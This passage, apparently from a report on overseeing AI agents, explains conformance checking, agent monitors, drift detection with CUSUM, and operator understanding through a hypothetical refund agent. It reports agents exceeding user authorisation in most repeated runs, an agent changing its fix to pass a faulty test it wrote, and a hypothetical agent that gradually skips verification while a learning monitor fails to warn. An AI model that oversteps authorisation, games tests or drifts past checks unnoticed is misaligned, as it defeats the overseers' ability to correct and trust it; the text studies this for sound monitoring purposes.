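Rehse and colleagues describe alignments as the current state of the art. An alignment pairs the trace with the closest complete path through the process. *Federated Conformance Checking* (2025) defines three kinds of move. A synchronous move is a step that occurs in both the trace and the process. A log move is an event in the trace with no counterpart in the process at that point, and a model move is a step the process requires but the trace lacks. The standard penalty is 0 for a synchronous move and 1 for each of the other two.

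For the refund with the early payment, the result is:

| Trace | Process | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| receive | receive | 0 |
| verify | verify | 0 |
| pay | – | 1 |
| check policy | check policy | 0 |
| – | approve | 1 |
| – | pay | 1 |
| notify | notify | 0 |

The total is 3, the lowest possible for any alignment. At most four steps occur in the same order in both columns, so at least one of the trace's five events and two of the process's six steps must be unmatched.

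In the worst case nothing matches, and the cost is 5 + 6 = 11. Fitness is 1 minus the best cost divided by the worst, so here it is 1 − 3/11 = 0.73. A second alignment also has a cost of 3. It pairs up the two payments and treats the policy check as the misplaced step, so it describes a policy check that came too late, while the first alignment describes a payment that came too early. Because their costs are equal, cost can't be used to choose between them.

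A refund that lacks only the approval needs one model move, so its fitness is 1 − 1/11 = 0.91. That score is high even though approval is the most important step, and a refund that lacks only the message to the customer gets the same score.

The retailer can correct this with weights. If it gives a missing approval a weight of 10 and leaves every other weight at 1, the worst case for each of these traces rises to 20.

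| Refund | Fitness at equal costs | Fitness if a missing approval costs 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Early payment and no approval | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| Only the approval missing | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Only the notification missing | 0.91 | 0.95 |

*Towards Multi-perspective conformance checking with fuzzy sets* (2020) makes the penalty for a deviation grow with its size. A refund one euro over a limit would then carry a smaller penalty than one 300 euros over.

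The retailer chose the figure of 10 by judgement, because it can't be calculated. Weights also have little effect on averages. If one refund in 500 lacks approval and scores 0.50 while the rest score 1, the average is still 0.999. The retailer should therefore use a rule to count missing approvals separately, and use alignments to find differences that nobody thought to write a rule for.

### Monitors for agents

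A monitor needs something to compare an agent's work with, such as a set of rules, traces of earlier work, or labelled examples of errors. Five projects from 2026 cover these options, but none tested its monitor on an organisation's live work.

*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) scores traces against weighted rules written in temporal logic. A trace's score is the share of the total weight that belongs to rules it didn't break. The paper tests seven models on 12 artificial workflows, in which tools with names like "tool_a" do simple arithmetic and a correct run takes between 2 and 50 calls. The models mostly chose the right tools but used them in the wrong order. Depending on the model, they passed between 11% and 69% of the checks on the overall sequence. DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed 15% of those checks but gave the right answer in 94% of its runs.

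The researchers then let the monitor intervene. In one setting, it blocked a forbidden call and gave a warning, but allowed the call if the agent repeated it unchanged. This improved compliance for five of the seven models. A harsher setting ended the run after repeated violations. Four of the models had their worst results in this setting because they had no chance to recover.

*Agent Behavior Mining* describes a smaller demonstration, a workshop in which 18 practitioners used a simulated coffee shop run by four agents. They produced 371 cases, some with failures that the researchers had provoked. Conformance checking showed that the ordering agent had failed to calculate the total. In one group of similar orders, the agent that made the coffee estimated the preparation time in 13 cases and skipped the estimate in 4, but completed the orders either way. Most practitioners (78%) chose such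 variants as the most valuable thing they had seen. Vu and colleagues did not measure whether the practitioners made better decisions as a result.

If nobody has written rules for a process, a program can learn the process from traces. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) build a state machine with one state for each type of event, plus a starting state. They allow one event to follow another if that pair occurs in the traces, but generally drop pairs that occur only once. On 12 public datasets, the machines had 7 to 43 states and could replay nearly all new traces.

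Whether a trace fitted the machine did not help predict failure. The AUROC, which is the probability that a failed run gets a higher risk score than a successful one, was about 0.50, the same as chance. A classifier trained on labelled successes and failures did much better, reaching 0.94 on the dataset where it did best. It used details such as how often the agent visited each state and how surprising its moves were.

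They also built a simple monitor to stop failing runs early. On one set of programming tasks, it achieved an F1 score of 0.904 after about a third of the run. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught. Because 84% of the runs in that dataset failed, a monitor that raised an alarm every time would have scored higher, at 0.914.

In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to detect errors, using labelled examples. They inserted an error into a copy of each of about 31,700 correct runs and had another model continue from there, so they knew where every error began. The trained detector reached an F1 score of 82%, compared with 70% for the best untrained model. It identified the faulty step in 54% of cases, while no untrained model exceeded 9%. When the researchers left one field out of the training and tested the detector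 on it, it still recognised errors well but located only 38% of them. Half of the test runs contained an error. Errors are much rarer at the retailer, so a larger share of the alarms there would be false.

In the fifth project, *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) monitor a programming agent while it is running. Their system, LivePlan, checks each proposed step for ten patterns. They call these patterns drifts, although several are single deviations in the sense used here. LivePlan blocks steps such as submitting a repair without testing it. If the agent has merely spent a long time on one phase, LivePlan lets it continue and adds advice. A second language model may write the advice, but only after a fixed rule has detected a problem.

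With LivePlan, the share of software faults that the agents repaired rose by 9.9 percentage points on average. When the second model instead reviewed the work every five steps, whether or not a rule had detected anything, the agents failed to repair 44 faults on the harder benchmark that they had repaired without help, compared with 11 under LivePlan. Some of these losses are chance, since agents vary from run to run, but the reviewing model also gave misleading advice.

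| Project | Needs in advance | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elkoussy and Perez | Rules and weights from experts | Any broken rule, at the exact step | Errors that no rule covers |
| Vu and colleagues | A process model and a detailed log | Skipped steps, extra steps and unusual routes | The reason, if the log contains no reasoning |
| Cho and colleagues | Many traces, with labels if it is to predict failure | New sequences and signs of failure | Errors that are common in the traces |
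| Liu, Zhang and colleagues | Thousands of labelled errors | Errors similar to the labelled ones, including loops | Unfamiliar errors, and often the exact step |
| Liu, Dehghan and colleagues | Rules about phases, and a time limit based on past runs | Skipped phases, loops and long delays | A wrong repair that went through every phase |

### Deviations that help

*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by the group behind LivePlan, shows that some deviations are sensible. It covers 21,120 runs in which four models tried to repair software faults. The standard instructions were to find the relevant code, reproduce the fault with a test, repair it and validate the repair. One model, GPT-5 mini, often skipped reproducing the fault when it was easy and the report already showed where to look, but followed the instructions more closely when the fault was hard.

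The model followed the plan slightly more closely in its failed runs than in its successful ones, though the difference may be due to chance. Two of the other models followed it significantly more closely in their successful runs. Compliance is therefore an unreliable guide to quality, but a deviation isn't evidence of good judgement either.

Following the written plan could make the results worse. In some runs, an agent wrote a faulty test while trying to reproduce the problem, then kept changing its fix to pass that test. Without a plan, the same model skipped the test and fixed the problem, though the researchers suspect it may have seen some of the solutions in training. Agents generally did worse with a plan that left out a necessary step than with no plan.

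The researchers could make these comparisons because the benchmark checks whether each repair works. The retailer has no equivalent test for its refunds. If the agent skips the policy check and pays, the customer is satisfied and the case closes, whether or not the refund was due.

### Rasmussen's boundaries and practical drift

A deviation is visible in a single trace. To call it an adaptation, someone also has to know that it served the purpose of the work better than following the written process would have. Drift is a gradual change in which no single step looks alarming, so detecting it takes many traces over a long period. One skipped step can be a deviation, an adaptation and part of a drift at once.

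Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, proposed an explanation of drift in 1997. He pictured work as moving within a space that has three boundaries. If it crosses the economic boundary, the organisation goes bankrupt. If it crosses the workload boundary, people can't keep up. If it crosses the boundary of acceptable performance, accidents happen. Managers push for efficiency and staff look for ways to save effort, and together these pressures move the work towards the third boundary. People notice costs and tiredness every day, but they may find out where the third boundary was only by crossing it.

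Andrew Hatch, an engineering manager at Cisco ThousandEyes, applied this model to AI in a talk at QCon San Francisco, a software conference, in November 2026. Drawing on his experience as an engineer, he argued that AI speeds up the movement, and pointed to pressure to make agents cheaper, give them more work and release many more code changes. He also said that developers are usually most aware of the performance boundary, because failures set off alerts. Crashes do set off alerts, but a skipped safeguard can go unnoticed until someone needs it.

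An agent does not get tired, but the people who run it can still push it toward less thorough work, for instance by choosing a cheaper model or shortening its instructions. A monitor can add to this pressure. The TrajAD detector is trained to flag a run as faulty if a shorter one would have reached the same result, so a second look at the order before a large payment would count as an error.

In April 1994 two American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. Over the previous three years, the units involved had adapted the official procedures to their own daily work, which Scott Snook, a US Army officer who studied organisations, called practical drift in his book *Friendly Fire* (2000). For example, the helicopters were using a different radio frequency from the jets and an identification code that was wrong for the area. Such habits caused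 little trouble while the units worked separately. When the units suddenly had to coordinate, each relied on the others to follow procedures that those others had stopped following.

The same could happen at the retailer without anyone being careless. The refunds team might let the agent stop checking whether parcels have come back because warehouse staff also check, while the warehouse staff stop because they think the agent still does it.

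### A redundant check

Suppose the retailer accepts refund requests only through an online form. Customers must log in and choose from a list of their own orders, so the agent's purchase check repeats what the form has already done. In January the agent starts skipping the check in a few cases, and by summer it does so in nearly all of them. Each check took 20 seconds, so at 10,000 refunds a week, customers together wait about 55 hours less a week. Nobody finds a wrong payment in a year.

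Each of these refunds is a deviation, with a fitness of 0.91 when every mismatch is weighted equally. The rise from a few cases to nearly all is drift. Judging by the year's results, it is also an adaptation, because the same people received the same money sooner.

Those results are weaker evidence than they look. The second check matters only when the first one fails. If the form never linked a request to the wrong order that year, half a million refunds don't show what happens when it does.

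The following January, the retailer starts to accept requests by email, so anyone who has found an order number can ask for money without logging in. The agent does exactly what it did in December, but now it pays strangers. Skipping the check was useful only because customers had to log in to use the form, and neither the traces nor the written process recorded that.

The retailer could have dealt with this in the first year by asking what the verification was for and what else did the same job. If the form already did that job, the retailer could have removed the step for requests that arrive through the form and added "every request comes from a logged-in customer" to its list of assumptions, with an owner. The agent's work would have been the same, but the person planning the email service might have found out that refunds depended on the login. If nobody knew what the step was for, the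 retailer could have kept it for a random 5% of refunds, or 500 a week, to see whether it found anything.

The retailer should not run such a trial with the approval step, no matter how good the agent's record is, because the step itself is the protection.

### Monitors that learn the drift

Many monitors learn what is normal from recent traces, which avoids writing rules by hand and limits false alarms as the business changes. But if the agent's behaviour drifts, the monitor's baseline drifts with it.

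Suppose the share of refunds that an agent issues without verification rises by one percentage point a week, starting from zero. A monitor warns when this week's share is more than five points above the average of the previous four weeks. The difference is always two and a half points, so the monitor never warns, and after a year the agent skips verification in about half of all cases.

Common errors can pass as normal work even when their rate is steady. If 20 refunds a week go from the policy check straight to payment, a state machine like those Cho and colleagues build will accept that sequence, because it drops only pairs of consecutive events that occur once. Their machines were also worst at detecting missing steps. When the researchers deleted one event from a valid trace, the machines rejected between 61% and 98% of the altered traces, depending on the dataset.

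Agents can be consistent in their errors. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026), agents sometimes went beyond what the user had authorised. On tasks where they did so at least once, they did so in about 83–86% of repeated runs. A monitor that looks for unusual behaviour will have trouble detecting an error that occurs in most runs.

Organisations can address this objection by keeping a fixed reference alongside the monitor that learns. In the example above, comparing the current share with the share before the change began would give a warning in the sixth week. The reference can be the written process or a set of old cases that people have checked.

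*Who Drifted* (2026) uses checked cases to solve a related problem. When a language model grades the work of another AI system, lower grades may mean that the system has got worse or that an update has changed the grader. The paper proposes having the grader periodically re-mark a fixed set of items with human labels. These marks can shift when the grader changes but are unaffected by changes in the system. The retailer could do this with 200 old refunds that its staff have judged.

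Fixed cases are also useful when the retailer updates its agent. *RADE* (2026) proposes running the old and the new version on the same stored requests and measuring how often they choose different outcomes:

*D* = Pr[*g*ₜ(*x*) ≠ *g*ₜ₊₁(*x*)]

Here *x* is a request and *g*ₜ(*x*) is what version *t* does with it, such as answering, refusing, passing it to a person or authorising an action. *D* is the share of requests whose outcomes differ between versions, so 10 differences in 1,000 requests give 0.01. A change may be an improvement, so the measure only shows which requests somebody should review. It also misses changes within one type of outcome, such as a refund of 250 euros instead of 25, because both versions authorised a payment.

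Comparing each version only with the one before it has the same weakness as learning from recent traces. If each of 12 updates changes the outcome of a different 1% of requests, *D* never exceeds 0.01, but the last version produces a different outcome from the original on 12% of requests. The retailer should therefore also compare each new version with the first one it approved.

Fixed references go out of date. If the retailer removes the verification step for good reasons but doesn't update the reference, nearly every refund will set off a warning. Someone has to update the reference deliberately and record why. If software updates it automatically from recent work, the reference will drift along with the work.

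With both in place, the combination of warnings is informative:

| Comparison with recent traces | Comparison with the fixed reference | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | No warning | An unusual week within the process, such as the returns after Christmas |
| No warning | Warning | Slow drift, a long-standing error, or a change that nobody wrote down |
| Warning | Warning | A sudden departure, perhaps after an update |
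| No warning | No warning | The agent is working as before and as the process requires |

The last row includes the refunds for the power banks.

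## When the context has changed but the process has not

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and feedback, warned in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) about machines that make decisions for people. He likened them to the magic in old stories such as W. W. Jacobs's *The Monkey's Paw*, in which a father wishes for money and gets it as compensation for his son's death at work. The wish comes true exactly as he worded it. Wiener expected decision-making machines to carry out instructions just as literally if they could not learn.

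Woods (2025) warns in *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* that a literal-minded system cannot tell whether its model of the world fits the world it is in. When the two differ, actions that suit the model may do harm in the real world. Woods also summarises a study by Rayo and colleagues of 18 aviation incidents and accidents. One of its themes is that wrong sensor data can make an aircraft's automation misbehave in ways the crew find hard to understand.

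The refund agent is in this position when it tells a customer to keep a dangerous power bank. Context means the facts about the world, the organisation and the purpose on which the correctness of an action depends. A context change is a change in those facts that makes a previously correct action or process wrong. (The cells may have been faulty ever since the factory made them. What changed in October was that the manufacturer found out, so the retailer could now know that its message was dangerous.)

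Conformance checking cannot detect this change, however well the retailer tunes it. A power-bank refund from September and one from October contain the same six events, so both have a fitness of 1, whatever the weights. Testing the agent on old refunds that staff have judged would not detect the change either, because staff judged them when it seemed right to let customers keep their power banks. An agent that still let them do so would get full marks.

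Today's language models are not literal-minded in Wiener's sense. Their training covers a great deal about batteries, and one of them might well treat a hot power bank as a hazard without any rule about it. That is an advantage over older software, but it only helps with changes that resemble something in the model's training. A model cannot take account of last week's safety notice, this year's postage or a page that somebody forgot to update unless the information reaches it. Wiener also warned that machines that do learn, like a genie in a bottle, need not make the decisions their owners would have made. The psychologist Steven Pinker reads that passage as an early statement of what people now call the value-alignment problem.

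### Amazon's retail site in March 2026

Amazon's online shop had several outages in early March 2026. In a public statement, Amazon said that in one incident an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. It added that none of the incidents involved code written by AI.

If the wiki page was correct when it was written, the problem was a change in context. The engineer asked for advice, the tool consulted the company's documentation, and the engineer acted on the answer. A check of those steps might have found nothing wrong. Amazon did not say in its statement what the page was about or when it became outdated.

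The incident was probably not the biggest outage of that week. NDTV, citing a Business Insider report on internal documents, describes a disruption on 2 March in which customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout. The disruption led to about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders, and Amazon's AI assistant Q contributed to it. If Amazon is right that only one incident involved AI, the 2 March disruption was presumably the incident with the wiki.

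The larger outage came on 5 March. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that it began at around 2 p.m. Eastern time. User reports to the tracking site Downdetector peaked at about 22,000 and had fallen below 650 by 8:15 p.m. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, writes that customers could not check out, see prices or open their account information. NDTV puts the loss at 6.3 million orders, more than 50 times the figure for 2 March. Amazon blamed a software code deployment. According to documents that NDTV cites, somebody had changed the live system without using the formal documentation and approval process, but neither this explanation nor Amazon's mentions AI.

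The reported dates and causes suggest that the two events were separate, and Amazon describes them as unrelated, but news coverage often combined them. The headline of Roytburg's article attributes the website crash to the old wiki, and *Governing AI Agents*, a commentary from the Wharton business school, presents the six-hour outage and the bad advice as one story.

People also disagree about how much AI contributed to the wider pattern of incidents. The Financial Times reported that a briefing for a meeting on 10 March described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. According to Roytburg, the newspaper saw two versions of a document for that meeting, and someone had deleted the reference to AI from the later one. The document traced the pattern back to the third quarter of 2025, whereas Amazon's denial concerns outages within about a week. Because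 the two accounts cover partly different periods, both could be accurate.

Accounts also differ on what Amazon did next. The Financial Times reported that senior engineers would have to sign off AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon says reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools are false, but the Wharton commentary presents the extra reviews as fact. NDTV describes a 90-day programme under which two people must review changes to about 335 critical systems. A rule like that would apply whether or not the engineer had used AI, so it could exist even if Amazon's denial is true.

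Amazon also maintains that the cause of the wiki incident was unrelated to AI, and that its systems had let one team's error spread further than it should have. An old page can mislead someone who reads it directly, but that reader may notice that the last edit was years ago or that the page mentions a system the company has retired. A summary can easily leave out such clues. No public account describes what the engineer saw, so this is only a possible way the tool made the error more likely.

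The Wharton commentary blames a deeper weakness, the inability of language models to understand the world. The known facts do not require that explanation. If nothing on the page showed that it was out of date, even a perfect reader would have passed on bad advice. But Amazon used the word "inferred", so the tool may have added a mistake of its own.

Amazon has updated its internal guidance. The commentary recommends making agents cite up-to-date sources, and a tool that showed the source and its date beside each piece of advice would at least give an engineer a reason to check it. But a date is weak evidence, because somebody may have corrected a spelling mistake yesterday on a page that has been wrong for years, and a ten-year-old page can still be right. Comparing the page with the system it describes is a more direct check, but it only works if somebody is responsible for the page and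 makes the comparison.

### Inputs, right answers and rules

Suppose *x* is all the information the agent has when it decides, such as the product, the price and the customer's message, and *y* is the right decision. Statisticians write P(*x*) for how often each kind of case occurs and P(*y* | *x*) for how likely each decision is to be right in a given kind of case, and either can change without the other.

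A change in inputs means that P(*x*) changes while the right answer for each kind of case stays the same. After Christmas, for instance, far more requests come from people who received the item as a present and have no order number. Suppose the agent decides 98% of ordinary cases correctly but only 80% of those involving presents. Its overall accuracy is 97.1% when presents make up 5% of requests and 90.8% when they make up 40%. Its error rate has roughly tripled, although it handles each kind of case as well as before. The retailer can test the agent on cases involving presents or send them to staff, without changing its refund policy.

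When the relation between inputs and right answers changes, P(*y* | *x*) changes, as it did for the power banks. The same message about heat, for the same product at the same price, needed a different answer in October than in September. More examples from before the change will not help the agent, because their answers are now wrong. The retailer has to change the rule or give the agent the missing fact, which here is the safety notice.

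Sometimes the process itself changes the context. Wiener quotes a 1948 review of his earlier book by a Dominican friar, Père Dubarle, who considered whether machines might one day govern societies. Dubarle objected that human affairs resemble games with incomplete rules, and that the rules change over time, partly in response to the situations the game creates. He cited the Gallup poll's experience in the 1948 US election as a good example. At the retailer, customers may discover that the agent pays small claims without asking for the item back, and some may start to claim for undamaged goods. The refund policy would then have made a message about a broken lamp weaker evidence that a lamp is broken.

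A change in purpose or rules is different again, because it begins with a decision. Suppose the retailer's managers decide in spring to repair and resell returned goods to reduce waste. Telling a customer to keep a slightly damaged lamp is now wrong, although the lamps, the postage and the customers have not changed. A new consumer law could have the same effect immediately. Analysing past refunds could not reveal either change, so somebody has to tell the people who maintain the agent.

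One event can involve all three. If a safety authority bans the power bank, more owners will write in, they will need a different answer, and the retailer will have new legal duties. Distinguishing the three is still useful because a team that notices only the increase in messages may add capacity, and the agent will then send the wrong answer faster.

### Documents, tools, models and workload

Traditional model monitoring was designed for systems like credit scores, which have fixed inputs and a fixed formula. Xie (2026) points out in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that with language models, drift may also occur in the model, the retrieval system, the tools, user feedback or the refusal policy. An agent's surroundings can therefore change in places the retailer's staff never work on.

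Retrieved documents are one such channel, as Amazon's wiki incident illustrates, and memory is another. Suppose the refund agent keeps notes on past cases, and in September it records that customers may keep faulty power banks. In October the retailer corrects the policy, but nobody thinks to update the notes. The agent now has two conflicting instructions, and no manager would look in its notes for the old one.

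Tools can change while their names stay the same. Suppose the delivery company starts using the status "delivered" for parcels left with a neighbour as well as those handed to the customer. The agent looks up the order, reads "delivered" and refuses a refund to someone whose parcel never reached her. The trace contains the same tool call and the same result as thousands of correct refusals. Only the meaning of "delivered" has changed, and if the delivery company recorded that anywhere, it was in its release notes.

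Providers also update the models themselves. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) note in *Recursive Governance* that financial institutions usually validate a model at one point in time and then list it as approved. They warn that an agent validated yesterday may be running on a materially different model today, although nobody inside the institution has changed anything. Its instructions can also change if someone edits them outside the formal procedure. They add that an agent can keep producing the same mix of answers while its reasoning shifts, so monitoring the answers alone may miss the change.

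When the workload changes, people and software do the same job under different conditions. If one member of staff approves 96 refunds in an eight-hour day, they have five minutes for each. If returns rise to 480 a day, they have one minute. The log still contains an approval for every refund, and the payment rule still holds, but the approval protects the retailer much less than before.

Many of these changes have a date the retailer could look up, so it needs no statistics to find them. If it logs the versions of tools and documents as well as models, it can repeat its tests whenever one of them changes. Narayanan and Nagaraj propose automating this with an inventory that regularly queries the provider for the model version that is running. The inventory also records which agents depend on which others. In their simulation of 17 agents, one failure blocked the six agents that relied on the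 failed one, directly or indirectly, and left the other ten running. The design is useful, but the result follows from the rules they built into the simulation.

Little is known about how often such changes harm real deployments. In *Beyond Component Testing*, Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) sorted 262 papers on validating agents and similar systems by their main concern. Behaviour was the main concern of 105 papers, while only 14 focused on whether a system stays valid over time, the fewest of the five categories. The imbalance is large, although one reviewer did the screening and a count of papers does not measure their quality.

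Some of the precise figures on drift are also weaker than they look. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) reports that detectable drift appeared after a median of 73 interactions and that drifting systems completed 50.6% of their tasks, compared with 87.3% for stable ones. These figures come from 847 simulated workflows, so they depend on the simulation's assumptions and are not a sound basis for estimating how soon a working refund agent will go wrong.

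### The CUSUM test

When a change has no release note, the retailer has to find it in its data, which is hard because most measurements vary from day to day anyway. Suppose that on average 10% of each day's refunds are for goods damaged in transit, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread around the average) of 2 percentage points. If the average then rises to 13%, a single day at 13% isn't enough to show the change, because about one day in 15 was at least that high before.

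The simplest test gives an alarm when one day's figure is more than three standard deviations above the average, which here means above 16%. It treats every day separately and ignores the fact that yesterday was rather high as well. The CUSUM test, short for "cumulative sum", adds up the evidence over several days. The British statistician E. S. Page published it in 1954. Each day the retailer calculates:

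Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − m − k)

Here *x*ₜ is the day's percentage, *m* is the normal average and *k* is an allowance for ordinary variation. *S* is the running total, which starts at 0 and never falls below it, and the retailer gets an alarm when *S* exceeds a limit, *h*. With *m* = 10, *k* = 1 and *h* = 10, each day adds the amount by which the figure exceeds 11%, or subtracts the amount by which it falls short. In this invented series, the average rises on day 3:

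| Day | Damage claims | Change in *S* | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | +1 | 1 |
| 2 | 9% | −2 | 0 |
| 3 | 12% | +1 | 1 |
| 4 | 15% | +4 | 5 |
| 5 | 11% | 0 | 5 |
| 6 | 14% | +3 | 8 |
| 7 | 12% | +1 | 9 |
| 8 | 14% | +3 | 12, alarm |

The alarm comes on the sixth day after the change, although no single day goes above 16%. The allowance *k* stops ordinary variation from building up. The total tends to fall by one point on a normal day and to rise by two once the average is 13%. People commonly set *k* at about half the change they want to detect. For a three-point change that would be 1.5, so a value of 1 makes the test somewhat more sensitive to smaller changes.

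To compare tests, statisticians use the average run length, which SAS, a maker of statistical software, defines in its documentation as the expected number of samples before the test gives a signal. It should be long while nothing has changed and short once something has. Designers usually choose *k* and *h* from published tables of run lengths. An approximation by the statistician David Siegmund closely reproduces those tables:

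average run length ≈ (e^(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1) / (2Δ²)

Δ is the size of the change minus *k*, measured in standard deviations, and *b* is *h* in standard deviations plus 1.166. In the example, *b* is 5 + 1.166 = 6.166. After the rise to 13%, Δ is (3 − 1)/2 = 1, which gives a run length of 5.7 days. Before the rise, Δ is (0 − 1)/2 = −0.5, which gives about 940 days between false alarms.

If the figures follow a normal distribution, the chance of a day above the 16% daily limit is 6.7% once the average is 13%, so the alarm takes 15 days on average. SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)* gives one false alarm in about 370 observations for the usual version of this test, which has a limit on each side. The retailer is looking only for increases, so it gets half as many false alarms, or one in about 740 days.

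| Test | Average days to detect the rise to 13% | Average days between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM, *h* = 8 | 4.7 | 340 |
| CUSUM, *h* = 10 | 5.7 | 940 |
| CUSUM, *h* = 12 | 6.7 | 2,570 |
| Any day above 16% | 15 | 740 |
| Any day above 14% | 3.2 | 44 |

With *h* = 10, the CUSUM test detects the rise sooner than the 16% limit and gives fewer false alarms. It is faster because it uses information that the daily limit discards. In choosing *h*, though, the retailer has to trade speed against false alarms: raising it by 2 points delays detection by about one day and makes false alarms almost three times rarer. At 10,000 refunds a week, the rise means about 43 extra damage claims a day, or around 260 over a six-day delay and 640 over a 15-day delay.

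The daily limit is better at detecting sudden, large changes. If damage claims jump to 20%, the first day's rate will almost certainly be above 16%, while the CUSUM total usually needs a second day to pass 10. The retailer can run both tests, but this will produce more false alarms.

These figures assume that the days are independent, which is doubtful here. With about 1,430 refunds a day, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.8 points. The retailer observes 2 points, so most of the variation has other causes, perhaps storms, holidays or a careless week at one warehouse. Such causes tend to last for several days, and a CUSUM test adds up the resulting runs of high days. In practice, false alarms would therefore occur more often than once in 940 days. Xie recommends methods that model how each observation depends on earlier ones.

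Running more tests also produces more false alarms. A retailer that ran this test separately on 5,000 products would get about five false alarms a day. A poorly set threshold can do worse. In a simulation by Narayanan and Nagaraj, a common way of setting the threshold flagged about 90% of the highest-risk agents that had not drifted. The method did not match the threshold to the comparison that the monitor would make in use, and the false warnings disappeared when the researchers corrected this.

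Even a correct alarm doesn't identify the cause. The retailer may have a new carrier that drops parcels, customers who have learned to make false claims, or an updated model that files complaints about missing parts under "damaged". These require, respectively, better packaging, closer checks on claims and a correction to the agent. Somebody has to read the cases to find out which it is.

### Sepsis alerts during COVID-19

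The best-known example from a system in daily use involves sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Many American hospitals use software that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis from records such as temperature, pulse and laboratory results. The mix of patients changed in spring 2020, when hospitals postponed planned operations for many relatively healthy people and began admitting patients with COVID-19, whose signs overlap with those of sepsis.

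In a 2021 paper in *JAMA Network Open*, Andrew Wong and colleagues examined the effect in 24 US hospitals that used a model from the software company Epic. The number of patients fell by 35%, but the number of daily alerts rose by 43%. The share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. The University of Michigan's hospital switched its alerts off in April 2020.

The patients who stayed away can explain only part of this increase. Suppose there were 100 patients before, nine of them with alerts, and that none of the 35 who stayed away would have set off an alert. The nine with alerts would then be 14% of the remaining 65. The rest of the rise to 21% must come from new patients or from the remaining patients becoming sicker.

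The number of extra alerts that were wrong is harder to establish, because COVID-19 can itself cause sepsis and a count of alerts does not show which patients had sepsis. Whether or not the alerts were correct, nurses and doctors had to respond to more of them when they had little time to spare. Switching the alerts off removed that burden, but also any correct warnings the software would have given. The software had followed its formula throughout, so a check of its calculations would have found no fault.

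The change was at least easy to notice, because the number of alerts was available every day and changed sharply, and everyone in the hospitals already knew that something extraordinary had happened. Organisations that use agents will often have none of these advantages. Amazon's wiki incident is much more recent, but the public accounts contain no comparable series of measurements from before and after the page went out of date.

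### Changes that the data do not contain

A statistical test detects change only in what somebody measures. The retailer's CUSUM test tracks the share of damage claims. If owners of hot power banks choose "faulty" on the form, that share will not rise. A test on "faulty" claims might not react either, since a few dozen extra cases a week make little difference among thousands. The retailer could count claims for each product, or look for words such as "hot" and "smoke" in customers' messages, but it would have to think of the right words beforehand or accept many more false alarms.

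The most useful measurement would be the share of decisions that were wrong, but that requires knowing the right answers, which often arrive late. Suppose customers who are refunded too little usually notice on their next card statement, and the retailer hears about it 45 days after the refund on average. A test that needs six days of data would then raise an alarm about 51 days after the problem began.

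The retailer may never find out that its agent made a mistake. When the agent wrongly refuses a refund, some customers complain, but others shop elsewhere and the retailer records their cases as closed. When the agent refunds a customer for a dangerous battery and tells her to keep it, she may put it in a drawer and forget about it. The retailer learns of the mistake only if there is a fire and she connects it with the refund. Until then, her case looks like a success because she was paid quickly and didn't contact the retailer again.

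When the right answer is unavailable, Xie suggests monitoring substitute measures, including how often people correct the system and how consistent its retrieved information is. These are available sooner, but they can miss errors. Staff correct only the errors they see, and several documents can agree because they were all copied from the same outdated page.

The retailer can also have people judge a random sample of refunds, including cases that seem to have gone well. This provides correct answers that the retailer would otherwise never get. It catches many common errors but is likely to miss rare ones. If ten of the week's 10,000 refunds concern hot power banks, a random sample of 100 has less than a 10% chance of containing one. A reviewer who saw one would find six correct steps and a satisfied customer, and would still have to realise that the customer's remark about the heat mattered.

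## What operators understand, and how AI use can erode it

A reviewer who reads the refund for a hot power bank is more likely to see the danger if she knows that the retailer lets customers keep cheap items only to save postage. Operator understanding is a working model of how a system behaves and why people built it that way, good enough to predict what it will do, diagnose its faults and change it. To use that model, an operator also has to know what the system is currently doing and be practised enough to act. People often call all three "understanding", but an operator can lose any one and keep the others.

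### Naur's theory of a program

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur described the first of these, the model, in his 1985 essay *Programming as Theory Building*. He argued that programmers mainly produce a theory, which they build in their minds as they write the code. By "theory" he meant the ability to explain how each part of the program relates to something in the world and why it is written the way it is, and to judge how best to fit a change into the program.

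Naur gave the example of a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a machine. A second group of programmers wanted to extend it and had the code, full documentation and advice from the original group. In several of their proposals, they still failed to use facilities that the compiler already had and added patches that would have spoiled its design. The original group saw this immediately and suggested simpler solutions. Naur concluded that documents cannot convey the whole theory. This is one case, but it shows why recording reasons, the remedy for intent debt, may not be enough.

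If the carrier doubles its prices, someone at the retailer who has the theory of the refund process will think of the 30-euro limit without a reminder.

### Awareness and practised skill

In the best-known account of awareness, which the engineer Mica Endsley set out in 1995, people perceive the relevant facts, understand what they mean and project what will happen next. One of the retailer's staff might notice that 400 exceptions are waiting, realise that this is two days' work and expect anyone who writes now to wait until the day after tomorrow.

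Awareness can be out of date within an hour, while a good model of the system may last for years. Skill fades when people stop practising. The retailer could lose each of them separately:

| Lost | What happens at the retailer |
|---|---|
| The model | A new employee watches the queue closely and settles disputes well, but nobody has told her why the limit is 30 euros. When postage doubles, she does not think of changing it |
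| Awareness | The engineer who built the agent returns from three weeks' leave. She does not know that the provider updated the language model on Monday, so she spends the morning looking for a fault in her own code |
| Skill | An employee has approved the agent's proposals for two years. He knows the policy and today's queue, but when the agent fails, he needs 20 minutes for a disputed claim that used to take him five |

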